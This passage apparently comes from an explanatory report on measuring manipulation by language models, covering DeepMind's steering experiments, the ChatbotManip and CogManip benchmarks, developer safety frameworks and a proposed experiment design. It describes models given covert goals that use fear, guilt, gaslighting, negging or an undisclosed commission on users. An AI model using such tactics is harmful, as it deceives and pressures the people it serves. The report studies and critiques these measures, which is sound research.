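The researchers recorded four outcomes. The belief measures depended on where a person started. Someone who started on the opposite side from the model or cards counted as having "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint of the 100-point scale. Someone who started on the same side, or exactly at the midpoint, counted as having strengthened their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end. For example, a person who opposed a policy with a rating of 40 would have to drop to 20 or below to count as strengthened.

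The other two outcomes were actions. Participants could make a commitment in principle by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. They could also commit money by giving up part of a bonus for a donation or a supplement trial, or by staking it on their chosen funds.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of the 200 people who talk with the savings chatbot open the account, as do 50 of the 200 who read a leaflet. The odds are 80 ÷ 120 = 0.67 for the chatbot and 50 ÷ 150 = 0.33 for the leaflet, so the odds ratio is

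0.67 ÷ 0.33 = 2.

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Here the odds ratio is 2, but the chatbot's users were 1.6 times as likely to open the account, since the shares were 40% and 25%.

In the table, each cell gives the odds ratio against the cards for explicit steering and then for non-explicit steering.

| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
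| Flipped belief | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The model changed people's beliefs more reliably than it got them to commit money. Its effect on whether they committed money was statistically significant only in finance, where 62% of participants staked some of their bonus under explicit steering and 60% under non-explicit steering, compared with 52% of those who read cards.

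### More cues without more persuasion

In the policy conversations, explicit steering more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two kinds of steering. Across all three subjects, only three of the twelve comparisons showed a significant difference, two for the belief measures in health and one for strengthened belief in finance. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more manipulative cues does not necessarily make a model more successful, and that developers need to measure propensity and efficacy separately.

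The evidence for this is narrow. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had validated the judge only on that subject. Nobody knows how many more cues the model used under explicit steering in the health conversations, where explicit steering did make a difference. Explicit steering may also have had a modest effect in the policy conversations. About 49% of the people who could flip did so under explicit steering, compared with 46% under non-explicit steering. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval of −3 to +9 percentage points for the difference.

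The two prompts may also have changed the amount of factual information in the model's replies, not just the number of cues. A sentence that appeals to guilt leaves less room for facts, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the amount of factual information accounts for much of a chatbot's persuasiveness. The cues might therefore have had some effect of their own while displacing arguments that worked better.

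The researchers also looked at individual cues. People were less likely to change their beliefs or act as the model urged when their conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt, but more likely to change their beliefs when the conversations contained othering or doubt about their surroundings.

Guilt may still work. The model may have turned to it when someone was already resisting, so the resistance could have caused the guilt trip rather than resulted from it. The researchers also ran many tests without correcting for their number. With 20 independent tests and no real relationships, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. They say they left out the correction to explore potentially meaningful effects. They also revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's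 King (2026) says only that some tactics may be more likely to lead to harmful outcomes and that this needs further research.

If fear and guilt really did put people off, the 2024 definition would miss some attempts at manipulation, such as a clumsy guilt trip, because it covers only output that is likely to influence someone. A count of cues includes these failed attempts, which is reasonable if the aim is to find out which manipulative tactics a model uses. It is less clear that a user who dismissed a guilt trip has suffered process harm.

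### Differences between subjects and countries

The model was most effective relative to the cards in finance and least effective in health. Under non-explicit steering, it was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening people's preference for a supplement.

Much of this pattern comes from the cards. Only 17% of people who read the finance cards strengthened their belief, compared with 58% of those who read the health cards. Under explicit steering, the figures were 49% in finance and 59% in health. On this measure, the model had a higher success rate in health but barely exceeded the cards there. It did flip more people in finance (65%) than in health (55%).

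Akbulut and colleagues accept that the cards could explain part of the difference. They presented the health cards as reviews by focus group members, which may have appealed to people more than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. They also suggest that safety training made the model less engaging on health, where participants found it more repetitive and less helpful.

Outcomes also varied by country, with participants in India differing significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and policy, for example, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action or give up money, but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. The researchers pooled the conditions for these comparisons, so the results don't show whether the AI's advantage over the cards differed by country.

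### Manipulation or a good conversation

Participants who talked with the model could ask what would happen to the risky fund in a recession, while those who turned over cards could not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have helped participants engage with the technical details of the finance task. If so, an honest chatbot might have persuaded just as many people to stake their bonus. The odds ratios combine the effect of having a conversation with the effect of the model's covert goal and tactics, and the experiments can't separate them. The simulated conversations included a helpful chatbot, but no real people to persuade.

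The researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because people may have changed their minds in response to good arguments as well as manipulative cues. The name is accurate, and for the same reason, the odds ratio of 4.76 does not measure manipulation.

The fund experiment does not measure harm either, because neither fund was a bad choice, and a participant who moved money from the risky one to the stable one may have been sensible. The researchers, who had ruled out causing real harm, reply that small changes in an experiment can indicate a larger risk outside it. Sabour and colleagues instead addressed this problem by designing hypothetical choices with one best option.

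### Asking people to label conversations

Other researchers start with people's judgements of transcripts. For *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had language models write whole conversations, including the user's side. They instructed the chatbot to use one of seven tactics, to be persuasive, or simply to be helpful. The tactics came from Noggle's encyclopedia article on manipulation and included guilt trips, peer pressure and "negging" (making someone feel bad about themselves so that they will comply). Seven paid annotators then rated 553 conversations.

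They judged 84% of the conversations with a prescribed tactic to be manipulative, along with 75% of those in which the chatbot only had to be persuasive and 10% of the helpful ones. The 75% looks far higher than Gemini's 8.8%, but the units differ, since one figure counts conversations and the other counts replies. If each reply had an independent 8.8% chance of containing a cue, a conversation with five replies would contain at least one with probability

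1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ = 37%.

Much of the remaining gap could come from older models, simulated users, or Gemini's instructions not to deceive.

The annotators agreed fairly well on whether a conversation was manipulative, with an alpha of 0.61, but less well on which tactics it used. Alpha was 0.59 for peer pressure, 0.38 for gaslighting, 0.23 for guilt trips and 0.17 for negging. Alpha can understate agreement when nearly all the conversations fall into one category, so Contro and colleagues also used AC1, a statistic less sensitive to this. AC1 was 0.80 for manipulation in general but only 0.24 for gaslighting. This low agreement weakens their finding that 56% of the merely persuasive conversations contained gaslighting. They define gaslighting as making someone doubt their own judgement and rely more on the manipulator's advice, but almost any successful argument against a person's view makes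 them doubt their judgement to some extent.

Contro and colleagues also tested whether software could reproduce the labels. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 96% of the conversations that people had labelled manipulative, and 87% of its flags were correct. It was less accurate at identifying the tactic. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector, averaged 0.62 across all categories. In the fear category, it found 91% of the cases, but only 48% of its flags were correct.

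Even the general detector would be of little use for monitoring real conversations, because most of the test conversations were manipulative and most real ones presumably aren't. The figures imply that it wrongly flagged very roughly 30% of the non-manipulative conversations. If 100 of a company's 10,000 conversations were manipulative, it would find 96 of them but also flag about 3,000 others, so only about 3% of its warnings would be correct. Contro and colleagues likewise conclude that current detectors would raise too many false alarms.

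### A benchmark with simulated users

The benchmark *CogManip*, from June 2026, compares models on 1,000 scenarios in which a model advises a simulated user over four turns, on anything from shopping to a career change. GPT-4o played the user, and a version of GPT-4o also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies, for a maximum total of 150. Of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest average totals, above 30. GPT-5.4 scored much lower even though it is about as capable, which suggests that more capable models are not necessarily more manipulative.

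The instructions given to the models and the judge make the totals hard to interpret. Every model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's vulnerabilities. The judge read the model's private reasoning as well as its replies, and was instructed not to give a score of zero lightly and to count even one extra sentence of empathy if the model had planned it. High scores may therefore mainly reflect how readily a model pursues a hidden goal and how readily the judge sees manipulation in its behaviour. When 14 people scored 1,680 of the conversations, their scores correlated moderately with the judge's (0.459, after adjusting for how harshly each person marked).

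*CogManip*, unlike the DeepMind study, found a close association between tactics and effects. Conversations with higher manipulation scores had lower scores for the user's resistance, with a correlation of −0.89, and emotional blackmail had the strongest association of any strategy. But the simulated user was instructed to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the AI targeted its weaknesses, and the same judge gave both scores. This setup would produce such a correlation whether or not the tactics work on people. The DeepMind results on fear and guilt have their own faults, but they come from human participants, who could resist persuasion.

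A model's rank on one benchmark may also reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models on 13,590 scenarios in six settings, including negotiations and tasks that a model carries out on its own. It ranked the models by how often they manipulated in each setting. The rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.055. Instructions and incentives mattered most when a model could misrepresent what it was going to do, and task difficulty mattered most when it could misrepresent facts.

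### How developers use the tests

Developers have begun to include manipulation in the safety tests they run on new models. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added it to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks (Google DeepMind, 2025). The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes further precautions. The level for manipulation concerns models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

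Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed harmful manipulation among four domains of severe risk, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. King writes that the company bases its manipulation tests, including those of Gemini 3 Pro, on Akbulut and colleagues' experiments. King calls the capability level exploratory and warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company plans to study audio, video and images, and AI agents that can act for users. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, still includes harmful manipulation as a form of misuse.

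Efficacy under explicit steering is the most relevant result because the capability level concerns misuse. A person who wants to manipulate voters will tell the model to do so and will care only whether it works. For a company that only gives its chatbot a sales target, the rate of cues under non-explicit steering is more informative.

Neither result is enough to decide whether to release a model. The published study compares different instructions for one model, so it doesn't show whether that model is more manipulative than its predecessor. To find out, a developer could run both models in the same experiment. An odds ratio of 2 for changing people's minds about a policy could result from propaganda or from good teaching, so the developer would also need to decide in advance how large an effect would be unacceptable.

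### What each measure assumes

Each measure fits some theories of manipulation better than others, and each would give a different result for the savings chatbot. Variant A of the chatbot conceals its commission, B invents a deadline, and C discloses everything but keeps asking.

| Measure | Theory it fits best | Variants it would detect |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of the eight cues | Trickery or pressure | B |
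| *CogManip* scores, which use the model's private reasoning | Hidden purpose | A and B |
| People's judgement of a transcript | Manipulation as a loose cluster of features | C, and B if they know the deadline is false |
| Change in belief | None | Any that persuades the user |
| Money given up | Harm, if the user loses by it | Any that costs the user money |

The eight cues miss variant A because they cover only what a chatbot says, and the problem in A is that the chatbot doesn't disclose a commission. They miss variant C because repetition is not on the list, although philosophers who treat manipulation as pressure would probably include it. Adding repetition would be easy, but detecting the undisclosed commission is harder because the judge would need to know the operator's business arrangements as well as the conversation.

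Change in belief becomes evidence of manipulation only in combination with something else, such as a cue, a concealed purpose or a worse decision.

### An experiment to isolate manipulation

To find out what manipulative tactics add to ordinary persuasion, researchers could vary the tactics and hold the arguments constant. A chatbot would write an accurate, relevant argument for one option. A second model would then add either a manipulative cue, such as an exaggerated danger, or a harmless sentence of the same length. A computer would choose between them at random for each participant, so the model could not use the cues only on people who are hard to persuade. Because the argument would already be written, the cues could not replace any of its facts.

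Another group would talk with an honest chatbot that had no goal and presented both sides. Everyone else would learn at the start which option the chatbot favoured, because under some theories, hiding its goal would by itself make its arguments manipulative.

In an invented example, attitudes move by 2 points with the balanced chatbot, 9 with the arguments and harmless sentences, and 12 with the arguments and cues. The one-sided arguments would then account for 7 points and the cues for 3. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the cues' 3-point effect.

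That would measure the effect of the cues, but not whether they made people reason worse. To measure that, the researchers could vary whether the recommended option was a good one. They could ask half the participants to imagine that they won't need their £5,000 for years, and the other half to imagine that they will need it next month. The recommended account would charge a penalty for early withdrawal, so it would suit only the first half.

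Suppose that, with harmless sentences, 60% of the people the account suits choose it, as do 20% of the people it doesn't suit. With the cues, these figures rise to 65% and 50%. The cues barely affected the people who had good reason to open the account, but they more than doubled the number who opened it against their own interests. Theories such as Gorin's, on which manipulation fails to track reasons, would predict this pattern. If the cues had instead raised the first figure to 80% and left the second at 20%, they would have helped people act on their reasons, and would be hard to call manipulative on those theories.
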